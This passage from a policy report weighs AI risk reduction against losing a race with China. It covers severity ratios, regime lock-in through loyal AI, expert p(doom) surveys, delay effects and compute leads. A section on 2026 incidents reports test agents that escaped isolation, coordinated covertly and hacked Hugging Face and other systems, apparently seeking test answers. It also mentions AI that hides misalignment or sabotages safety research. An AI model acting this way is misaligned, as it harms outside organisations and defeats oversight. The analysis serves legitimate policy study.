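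The two models nearly agree when risk aversion is about 1, but at 2 they differ by a factor of more than 4,000, mainly because life today has a different value in each. Jones sets a year of life at six years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at bare subsistence, and the numbers in their tables fit a world where people already consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which looks like consumption in dollars with subsistence at one dollar a year. On their baseline, a year of life is then worth more than 400 years' consumption, so hardly any gain in wealth could justify risking it. With Jones's value of life and the rest of their baseline unchanged, the tolerable risk is about 16% and the ratio is about 6.

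The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence for a very high severity ratio. The same applies to some of their other results, such as that if AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner should accept AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. Their estimates of what society should pay for safety depend less on this choice because they assume a risk aversion of 1. Under that assumption, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

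Jones's result for longer lives matters more for competition with a rival. As people get richer, extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI halved the death rate, the tolerable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%. A rival that led in AI might still sell its medicines abroad. In that case, losing the race would be much less bad than going without AI, and the severity ratio would be higher than these figures suggest. However, neither model assigns a value to political freedom, which a rival's victory might take away.

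Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), leaves out future generations. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per head. His baseline assumes that the extinction risk over the next decade is 1%, that half of it is removable, and that spending a full year's output would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, although in a third of them, mostly ones with a tiny risk or ineffective spending, it was best to spend nothing. Giving weight to just one future generation the size of today's population raises the baseline spending figure to 29.5%.

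The paper's figures also give a rough severity ratio for living Americans. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. If a rival's dominance reduced each American's consumption by a quarter for 40 years, each would lose ten years' worth, so extinction would be about 18 times as bad. Any value they put on lost freedom would lower that ratio.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that people value survival this way in practice. She looked at what the United States has spent on deflecting asteroids, which could also kill everyone. By her rough estimate, about $3 billion of spending cut the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Or they may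 find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or governments may hesitate to pay for protection that other countries get for free. The last two explanations seem at least as likely as the first, since in a 2023 survey only 9% of American adults said NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Low government spending is therefore poor evidence of what survival is worth.

### If the rival's victory never ended

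McMahan's case depends on a brief remark that Soviet domination "could not be expected to last forever". If AI made a rival's rule permanent, strategic loss would damage every future generation too. Many philosophers would call that an existential catastrophe, a term they use for any event that permanently destroys humanity's potential, even if people survive. This report classifies it only as a strategic loss, to avoid counting it twice, but it can be almost as bad as extinction.

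The effect on the ratio is easy to calculate. Let *L* be the share of life's value that people lose under the rival, *F* the number of future generations and *p* the chance that the rival's rule is permanent. If it is not permanent, assume that it ends with the present generation. Then

*R* = (1 + *F*) / [*L* × (1 + *pF*)]

The table uses a hundred future generations.

| Who counts, and how long the rule lasts | Life loses 10% of its value | 50% | 90% |
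|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people only | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| All generations, rule is temporary | 1,010 | 202 | 112 |
| All generations, 1% chance it is permanent | 505 | 101 | 56 |
| All generations, 10% chance it is permanent | 92 | 18 | 10 |
| All generations, rule is permanent | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

The first and last rows are the same because, if the rival's rule is certain to last forever, future generations lose the same share of their lives' value as the present one, so counting them doesn't change the ratio. The ratio approaches 1 only if the rule is permanent and so harsh that life is barely worth living. If life became worse than death for most people, the ratio would fall below 1 and losing to the rival would be worse than extinction. If the regime is permanent but tolerable, and people lose a tenth of what makes life good, the ratio is still 10.

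Advanced AI might let a regime last that long by removing several causes of instability in past regimes. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists among these causes foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and technological or social changes that favour new values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime can never be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but that permanent loyalty would be much easier to get from AI. The regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal model and continually replace its AI workforce with fresh copies. AI might also let a state bind itself to irrevocable threats. If such a state also became a world government, it would have no foreign competitors to bring it down.

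This weakens one of McMahan's reassurances. He thought the Soviets would have had great trouble controlling the United States because its people were so numerous and so hostile to communism. But an occupier with loyal machines might not need to find people willing to serve as informers, police and soldiers.

One reason to doubt that a rival's rule would be permanent is how little anyone knows about whether AI could make it so. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, a proponent of the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years counts it among the weakest parts of his own argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Human values are spread across many habits and intuitions, and they shift with experience. If AI systems store their values in a similar way, their loyalty might drift too. Restoring an old copy would undo the drift, but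 a frozen copy may cope badly with a changing world. Growiec and Prettner warn about this kind of AI, which cannot correct its goals when new dangers appear. A regime that depended on it might end in extinction.

To make its dominance permanent, a rival that won the race would also have to turn its advantage into control of the whole world, including countries with nuclear weapons, and then keep that control. Any leader could use loyal AI to entrench itself, including a faction in Washington or a company. If that is a real possibility, leading safely is less good than the comparison assumes, so preventing a rival from winning is worth less.

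Nobody has a sound estimate of *p*, but someone who gives a rival's victory a 10% chance of becoming permanent, and who expects life to lose between a tenth and a half of its value, gets a ratio of roughly 20 to 90. In the worked example, that range supports the restriction that cuts our chance of leading to 70%, because the break-even ratio is 6. It doesn't settle whether to adopt the restriction that cuts our chance to 60%, because the break-even ratio of 40 lies within the range. Opponents who think a victory for China would be permanent and would halve the value of people's lives get a ratio of 2. That is below both break-even ratios, so they should reject both restrictions, even if they care about future generations as much as anyone.

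### When tiny probabilities decide everything

If the severity ratio has no upper limit, the risk of extinction determines every policy choice, however small that risk is. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Suppose someone expects trillions of people to live in the future and sets the ratio at a trillion. A rule that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth adopting even if it guaranteed defeat by a rival.

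Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside come close to such a position in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They argue that because "extinction is forever", AI developers should first reduce existential risk to a negligible level, such as 0.001% per century. Some people say that each year of delay puts another galaxy out of humanity's reach. They reply that extinction could put the whole cosmos out of reach. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that arguments from the vast number of future people "overshoot" because they imply that governments should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They say democratic governments therefore cannot base policy on these arguments.

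Fanaticism is also a bad guide for someone who wants only to avoid extinction. A restriction might lower the risk by one in a billion because it slows development, or raise it by as much because a careless rival gains ground. Nobody can measure effects that small, so the decision would depend on which story the analyst happened to think of. A similar problem can arise in arguments for full speed. In Jones's model, if well-being has no ceiling and AI could deliver infinite consumption, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists prefer models in which well-being has a ceiling.

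One reply is to limit how much value an outcome can have. A ceiling on each person's well-being stops infinite wealth from justifying every gamble, but it does not limit the number of future people. Limiting the severity ratio requires a ceiling on the value of the whole future. For example, all later generations together might count for at most a hundred times as much as the present one. However, it is hard to justify the point at which additional good lives stop mattering.

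A second reply is to discount the future. At 3% a year, well-being a century from now counts for 5% as much as it does today, and well-being five centuries from now counts for almost nothing, so the total value of the future is finite. Jones finds that without any discount, the tolerable extinction risk falls to zero if AI only makes people richer. If AI also makes them live longer, a very low discount rate can have the opposite effect. In one of his examples, AI halves the death rate and a 91% risk becomes acceptable, because so many generations would enjoy the longer lives. The moral objection to discounting is that a death does not matter less because it happens later. A discount that reflects only the chance that humanity dies out for some other reason avoids this objection, but it would be tiny. Growiec and Prettner put humanity's expected lifespan under natural risks alone at hundreds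 of thousands of years or more, which corresponds to a discount of less than 0.001% a year.

Others propose ignoring probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. This matches how people treat many everyday dangers, but it makes the result depend on how a government divides up its decisions. The government could dismiss a thousand rules because each lowers extinction risk by less than one in a million, although together they might lower it by almost one in a thousand.

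A larger future makes extinction worse, but it also makes permanent rule by a rival worse, so the severity ratio cannot exceed 1/(*pL*) however many future generations there are. If the chance of permanence (*p*) is 1% and the loss in the value of life (*L*) is 50%, the limit is 200. Someone who appeals to trillions of future people therefore has to take lock-in seriously too. The limit does not apply when extinction is compared with ordinary harms, such as delayed medicines, which would still seem trivial beside so many lives.

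These disputes matter much less if the risk is several percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of the existential risk from AI were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A 5% chance of extinction means an expected 17 million American deaths. At $10 million each, that loss is worth about six years of the country's GDP, without counting future people. No plausible threshold for ignoring small probabilities would exclude 5%, and discounting at 3% a year reduces the value of a harm that arrives within 20 years by less than half. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

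But a slowdown might reduce that risk only slightly. A rule that cuts the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.99% and raises the chance of strategic loss by 1 percentage point breaks even if extinction is 100 times as bad as strategic loss. Someone who counts only living people would probably reject the rule, while someone who counts a hundred future generations and expects the rival's rule to be temporary would accept it. The less a slowdown reduces extinction risk, the more the decision depends on how much future generations count and how long a rival's rule would last.

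## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and how much would going slower reduce it?

The break-even test uses *a*, the number of percentage points by which a restriction lowers the likelihood of extinction, whereas most public argument about AI and extinction is about the likelihood itself. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and expects a few months' delay to halve it has an *a* of 2.5 points. That person has a better reason to slow down than someone who puts the risk at 50% but thinks the same delay would make no difference, which makes *a* zero.

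The level of risk still matters, because it sets a ceiling on the reduction.

### What AI researchers estimated in 2023

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They gave each respondent at most one of three versions of a question about extinction. They also asked nearly everyone about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and gave human extinction as their example of an extremely bad effect.

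| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The first event, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence has an extremely bad long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

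The figure in the second row should not be higher than the first. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two versions, but they were assigned at random and the groups were large, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

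The means are two to three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. The median is the typical researcher's estimate, but a government that weighted every respondent's view equally would use the mean, because the break-even test depends on expected harm.

Neither figure is very reliable. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and Grace and colleagues warn that expertise in AI does not make someone an expert forecaster. Small changes in wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey too. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do all *tasks* by 2047, but all *occupations* only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. The survey's report also describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they had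 first seen the odds of some other unlikely events.

The survey is also old. Its respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations, within three years. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) suggests this may be one reason the public began to worry. Respondents who expected to have decades to prepare may have given lower estimates of the risk than they would now.

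### Why other estimates are so far apart

Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, including about 3 percentage points from AI. They also cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 estimated the total at one in six, including about 10 percentage points from AI. The computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the risk from AI below 0.01%, while the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%.

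Some people who build AI systems hold views closer to Ord's than to LeCun's. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic backed him and wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Smith points out that laboratory staff had been resigning with similar warnings for years. Insiders know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but those who speak up may be more worried than colleagues who stay silent.

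Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a compilation of published estimates, warns that such figures differ in what counts as doom, over what period and under what conditions. Hubinger's figure covers deaths within ten years, while the first question in the 2023 survey had no time limit and included disempowerment. On the same question, his estimate would therefore exceed the survey median by more than the difference between 10% and 5%.

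Estimates also depend on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a version of the first survey question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than average, but the gap could have other causes too. The organisers added a remark about "unimpeded" AI development, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked the question more than two years later.

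*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, too, people who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher estimates of the risk. Perhaps studying the arguments persuades people, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study them, and neither survey can separate these explanations.

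Field also found that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent people may be unable to control. Averaging the two camps' risk estimates gives a number that hardly anyone in either camp believes, but a government that does not know which camp is correct can still be right to use it.

Nobody can check these numbers against past AI takeovers, because none have happened. A government should treat 5% as a summary of opinion rather than a measurement, and ask whether it would make the same decision if the figure were much higher or lower.

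### What the incidents of 2026 add

A different kind of evidence emerged in the summer of 2026, most notably from the Hugging Face incident that alarmed Amodei. OpenAI was testing its most advanced model on a hacking task so hard that the task's designers were unsure whether anyone could complete it. The company had meant to keep the AI agents isolated from one another, but InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 of them found a way to communicate and pursued goals that none could have achieved alone.

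*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how AI agents hacked Hugging Face over several days, coordinating on an unauthorised message board. The agents had escaped their test environment through previously unknown software flaws, apparently because they expected to find the test answers on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the attack and told OpenAI. Hugging Face's staff were puzzled that the intruder went after cybersecurity datasets instead of money. For the investigation, two METR staff members and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

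*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists other cases from the same summer. OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, downloaded US Census data with access keys they found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a parks app in Australia. The company has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a release cancelled over safety concerns have also set it back by weeks to months.

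The agents acted against human intentions on a large scale. They also got past the isolation meant to contain them, which weakens any plan that relies on studying a dangerous model in a sealed environment. But people stopped them, though it took days, so this was not a full loss of control.

The incidents are weaker evidence about extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, discussed the Hugging Face case in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks the agents were probably just trying to get a high score, though he adds that nobody can really see an AI's goals. An agent whose only goal is to score well on a test has little reason to seize lasting power. Kokotajlo expects later systems to pursue goals that take years, such as a company's profits or victory in a war, and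 to fail in correspondingly more ambitious ways.

In the 2023 survey, 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of the eleven listed traits to which the median respondent gave less than even odds. The agents displayed the first trait 17 years before 2043. They also gained access to other people's computers, but seemingly to pass a test, so it remains uncertain whether they have the second, more dangerous trait.

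How much the incidents should raise someone's estimate of the risk depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose such events are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Someone who put the risk at 5% should then raise it to about 9.5%. Kokotajlo notes that AIs had already disobeyed instructions, cheated on tasks and hacked systems, so anyone who knew of those cases should raise their estimate less. The incidents should have the largest effect on people who thought such behaviour was science fiction.

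### How extra time could reduce the risk

Extra time can help in several ways, but some of them work much faster than others.

The quickest option is to apply safety measures that researchers already know about. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank, cites ratings by SaferAI in which Anthropic has the highest overall score, at 35%. A company that adopted every best practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. The essay also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks that about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, might remove most of the problem. He has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to carry out. If he is right, even a few extra months could help a lot, provided companies used them for this work.

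Parrack argues that American laboratories are not on track to protect their models from a hostile state, and that going slower would give them time to do so. Model theft affects extinction risk as well as the competition with China, because a thief less careful than the developer could lose control of the model.

The slowest route is research on *alignment*, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough, and even a decade probably would not be enough if only humans did the research. Developers may have to stop and start again with a different design several times on the way to superintelligence. Aligned systems may also take longer to train. More testing does not help much if an AI knows it is misaligned and hides this until it no longer has to.

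He hopes that AIs as capable as the best human experts will do most of the research. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person does about eight years of human thinking in a month. If such systems were honest, a month of delay after they arrived would be worth far more than a month of delay before. But dishonest systems could spend that month sabotaging the research.

### How extra time could fail to help

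Companies may not use a slowdown to work on safety. A cap on the size of training runs does not by itself move anyone from building products to testing them, and companies would still compete for customers. A company could even spend the delay preparing a larger training run to start when the cap ended.

Computing power could also accumulate during a slowdown. Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement to slow down collapsed after some years, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Progress would then be more abrupt than if nobody had slowed down, and people would have less time to notice and correct problems.

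This danger is much greater for long delays than for short ones. If the stock of computing power doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 1.4 in six months and takes more than three years to grow tenfold. A short pause would still lose some of its effect, because companies would return with more chips and untried ideas. They might make up two or three months of lost time, so a six-month pause would delay dangerous systems by only three or four months.

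Long delays have other weaknesses. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post supporting a ten-year slowdown, points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Over a decade or more, a country might build dangerous AI with chips it had hidden, and better chips and algorithms might eventually let small groups do so on ordinary academic hardware. Meanwhile, the risks that AI could help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would continue. These problems matter little for a six-month delay, whose main weakness is that it may be too short to achieve anything.

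AI researchers disagree about whether slower progress would be better. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. Even with that assumption, which removes the fear of losing to a rival, 38% chose a faster rate, 35% a slower one and 27% the current one. Some may have chosen a faster rate for AI's benefits rather than because they thought it safer, and all respondents answered before the incidents of 2026. Respondents agreed much more on safety research, which 70% wanted society to prioritise more.

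### Estimates for whole plans

The most specific estimates of how policy would change the risk come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, and from people who worked on it. *AI 2040* describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project recommends this plan rather than predicting it, and puts the chance that something like it happens at 5–20%. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios (*First look*) that the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

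Plan D is at the other end, with companies racing as they do today. Ryan Greenblatt, who contributed to the scenario and was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, has estimated the chance that AI takes over under each plan. *The current bottleneck is political will* gives his estimates as about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. He has since raised the Plan A estimate to about 19%, so the estimated reduction in risk from following Plan A instead of Plan D has fallen from 38 percentage points to 26.

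Kokotajlo's figures suggest a somewhat larger effect. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues, and puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. If loss of control and total catastrophe were the same event, Plan A would reduce the risk by at least 35 percentage points.

These estimates deserve some weight because they come from people who have thought about the problem in detail. But those people are a small circle of collaborators who are much more worried than most AI researchers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Greenblatt also changed his estimate of the risk remaining under Plan A by a factor of nearly three, without any experience of such a plan to learn from, which is another reason for caution.

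The estimates also combine the effect of going slower with the effects of other changes. Under Plan A, companies publish how they train their models, governments inspect each other's data centres, and far more people work on safety than under Plan D, where perhaps ten people in each company try to put safety measures in place. The totals therefore don't show how much of the 26 points comes from the ten extra years. Both countries slow down together, so the figures do not apply to a restriction that the United States adopts alone.

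### What a delay of some months might achieve

The scenario includes a short delay in its Plan C, where the United States uses part of its lead over China for safety work but stays ahead, which limits the slowdown to a few months. Kokotajlo says the rules that fit within this limit would mostly address peripheral parts of the problem. Amodei, by contrast, expects one or two extra years to reduce the risk greatly. They seem to disagree about how the benefit grows with extra time.

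The table gives rough estimates of how much the first six months of delay would reduce the risk under three assumptions. The estimates use Greenblatt's newer figures, under which Plan A removes 26 of 45 percentage points of risk, and generously credit the whole reduction to the ten-year delay. The last column starts from a risk of 5%, the median in the 2023 survey, and applies the same proportional cut. Both columns assume that the rival slows down as well.

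| When the benefit arrives | Reduction if the risk is 45% | Reduction if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Only once researchers have solved alignment, years later | 0 points | 0 points |
| Evenly over ten years | 1.3 points | 0.14 points |
| Half of it in the first six months | 13 points | 1.4 points |

The first row matches Kokotajlo's view that a partial solution to alignment may be no better than none. The last row fits Shlegeris's list of neglected measures. Moving from the second row to the third changes the answer by a factor of ten, slightly more than moving from a 45% risk to a 5% risk. If the delay added 2 points of strategic loss, the break-even ratio would range from about 0.15 to 14 across those two rows and risk levels. In the first row, no severity ratio could justify the delay.

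No defensible estimate of how much a delay of some months would reduce the risk is therefore narrow enough to settle the question. Informed people could put the reduction anywhere from zero to more than 10 percentage points, and a delay could increase the risk if the rival does not slow down. A government can still judge where in that range a given policy falls. The large early gains in the last row come from safety work that companies could start today but have not done. A delay would reduce the risk by close to zero if companies could keep neglecting this work, but it could achieve much more in the same number of months if they had to do it.

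## How much would a slowdown cost in the competition with China?

The other half of the break-even test is *b*, the number of percentage points by which a restriction raises the chance of strategic loss. Opponents of a slowdown often argue that if the United States slows down, China wins. That argument requires four steps: the restriction slows American AI development, the American lead then shrinks or disappears, China turns its improved position into economic or military power over other countries, and that power lasts and does serious harm.

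Doubt about any step between a restriction and a strategic loss lowers the estimated chance of that loss. Suppose a restriction raises the chance that China leads by 30 percentage points. If a leading China has a 50% chance of gaining real power over other countries, and that power has a 50% chance of lasting, the chance of strategic loss rises by only 7.5 points. The earlier worked example instead counted every Chinese lead without a catastrophe as a strategic loss.

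### How much would restrictions slow American AI?

The safety laws that US states have passed so far should hardly slow American AI development. Laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test their models for dangerous abilities and report what they find. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that a company could do the testing for about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the $25–75 billion he expected GPT-6 to cost. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the true figure to about 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for the rules he expects safety advocates to ask for next, such as outside audits.

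With a 2% cost, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as big as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as big. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years of progress, so the company would lose three to six days. His inputs are informal guesses, but even if the true cost were ten times higher, the loss would be only one to two months.

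*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Much of the research it draws on concerns environmental rules, and one review it cites found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. That fits Alexander's estimate for testing and disclosure, but it helps little in judging a policy designed to slow development.

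Larsen and Dean (2026) propose such a policy in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They would cap the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, and let companies use the rest to serve customers or study safety. In their example, a company initially spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

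The United States might recover some of that year. Parrack suggests that a steady pace might not slow it much overall, because haste has already caused setbacks at OpenAI. But those setbacks lasted weeks to months, so avoiding them could offset a mild slowdown, not a year's delay.

### How large is the American lead?

A country's lead limits how far it can slow down alone. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes Amodei as holding that democracies can slow down by no more than their companies' lead.

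Analysts measure the lead either in months of progress or in computing power, which depends on the number and quality of a country's chips. Those who publish estimates have different aims. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, calls for tighter chip export controls in *2028* (2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for a slowdown. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a Hoover Institution publication, the writer Dan Wang urges Americans to settle their fears about AI so that they can pull ahead. The older figures come from two think tank reports, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*.

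| Source | Date of estimate | Lead in months | Lead in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | May 2025 | – | 6 to 1 |
| CSIS | End of 2025 | – | 3 to 1 in number of chips, more in power |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | At least several | 11 to 1 if export controls tighten |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | 4–8 | – |
| Parrack | October 2026 | A few | 9 to 1 |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | 6–9 | 7 to 1 |

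Given how much these people disagree about policy, their estimates in months are close. Test scores suggest a smaller lead. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes a 2026 Stanford study's finding that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". These findings may still be consistent with a six-month lead, because six months can amount to only a few points on a test where both countries' models score near the maximum.

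American models are less far ahead of China's than you would expect from the difference in computing power. By Alexander's conversion, a seven-to-one advantage in computing power should give a lead of 10 to 20 months. Anthropic attributes the smaller-than-expected lead to Chinese talent, loopholes in the export controls, and *distillation* (training a model on a better model's answers). It thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes and stopping the distillation.

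China probably won't close the gap in computing power soon on its own. Anthropic cites an analysis that estimates Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of that of the American chip designer NVIDIA in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that the four main American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years.

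### What the computing lead is worth

Parrack argues from this gap that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down. He thinks the lead in chips, which he puts at several years, matters more than the few months' lead in models. His version of a slowdown, like Larsen and Dean's, restrains research while companies keep deploying the models they have.

Extra chips speed up research because a laboratory can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both sides' models were equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller than the advantage in computing power because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. On these estimates, research speed grows roughly with the square root of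 computing power, so the American laboratory could match its rival's speed with under 30% of its chips and would still be about 30% faster with half of them.

The remaining chips can run AI workers in companies and, if necessary, the armed forces. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run nine times as many copies. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5, where China's total is one unit).

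Parrack considers three ways this argument might fail. One is that China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies keep competing with one another. If four American companies shared the country's chips equally, each would have 2.25 times as many as the Chinese project, and by the square-root rule its research would be only 1.5 times as fast. But pooling would leave China with fewer chips for other uses, because chips that train a frontier model cannot run factories or drones at the same time.

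Export controls might also fail during the slowdown. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if it sold China advanced chips. If the United States had only twice China's total computing power, and companies' shares of their own country's total stayed the same, the leading American laboratory would have fewer chips than its Chinese rival. It would then fall behind over time even at full speed. A failure of export controls is a real possibility, since the US government has already allowed NVIDIA to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

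Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident if it misjudges how close China is. The advantage in numbers that Parrack describes would give some protection, since nine AI workers can probably beat one of similar ability. It would help much less if the country that fell slightly behind faced superintelligence, just as nine average chess players voting on each move would not beat a grandmaster.

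### How long would the lead last?

The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States stopped all frontier development, China would need about a year to catch up, even though it is only four to eight months behind. China would take longer because it would no longer have new American models and methods to copy. This implies that China alone would advance at a third to two thirds of the current American pace. Parrack's figure of 1.9, which comes from a different line of reasoning, implies 53%, within that range.

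We can use that number to work out how long a slowdown could last. The table assumes a six-month lead and constant speeds. The right-hand column shows the case where China advances faster because it pools its chips or obtains more of them.

| American pace, compared with today | China alone advances at 50% of today's American pace | China alone advances at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (full pause) | Lead gone in 12 months | 7.5 months |
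| 25% | 24 months | 11 months |
| 50% | Lead does not run out | 20 months |
| 75% | Lead does not run out | 10 years |

Larsen and Dean's cap would cut capabilities research from 64% of a company's computing power to 15%. By the square-root rule, that company would then advance at just under half its former speed, which is close to the third row. If China really depends so heavily on copying, a cap that delays American AI by a year compared with full speed might leave America's lead over China almost unchanged.

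These figures support Amodei's claim that a slightly slower pace gives up little strategic advantage. His hope of gaining one or two extra years is harder to meet. At half speed, gaining one extra year takes two calendar years. The lead lasts that long in the middle column, but in the right-hand column it runs out after 20 months, when the slowdown has gained only ten months. A full one-year pause uses up the entire lead in both columns.

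The lead could be more valuable than the table suggests if AI starts to speed up research, because each month of lead would then cover more progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast of "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade". At that rate, six months of lead would equal five years of progress at the normal rate. The lead could also be easier to lose than the table suggests, because the calculation depends on somebody being able to tell how fast China is moving. Rendall and colleagues stress that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

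The AI Futures Project points out that the United States could reverse a slowdown if Chinese dominance became imminent. As an illustration rather than a forecast, it describes a safety regime that lowers the chance of AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the country stays ahead. Such a regime would be a risk-superior move while the lead lasted, but only if the government was willing to lift it in time.

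### The case for staying ahead

The strongest argument for guarding the lead starts with the risk that an authoritarian government could use it for repression. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may free dictators from relying on people to enforce their rule. Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Better AI would make such systems cheaper and more thorough, and China already exports the technology to other autocrats.

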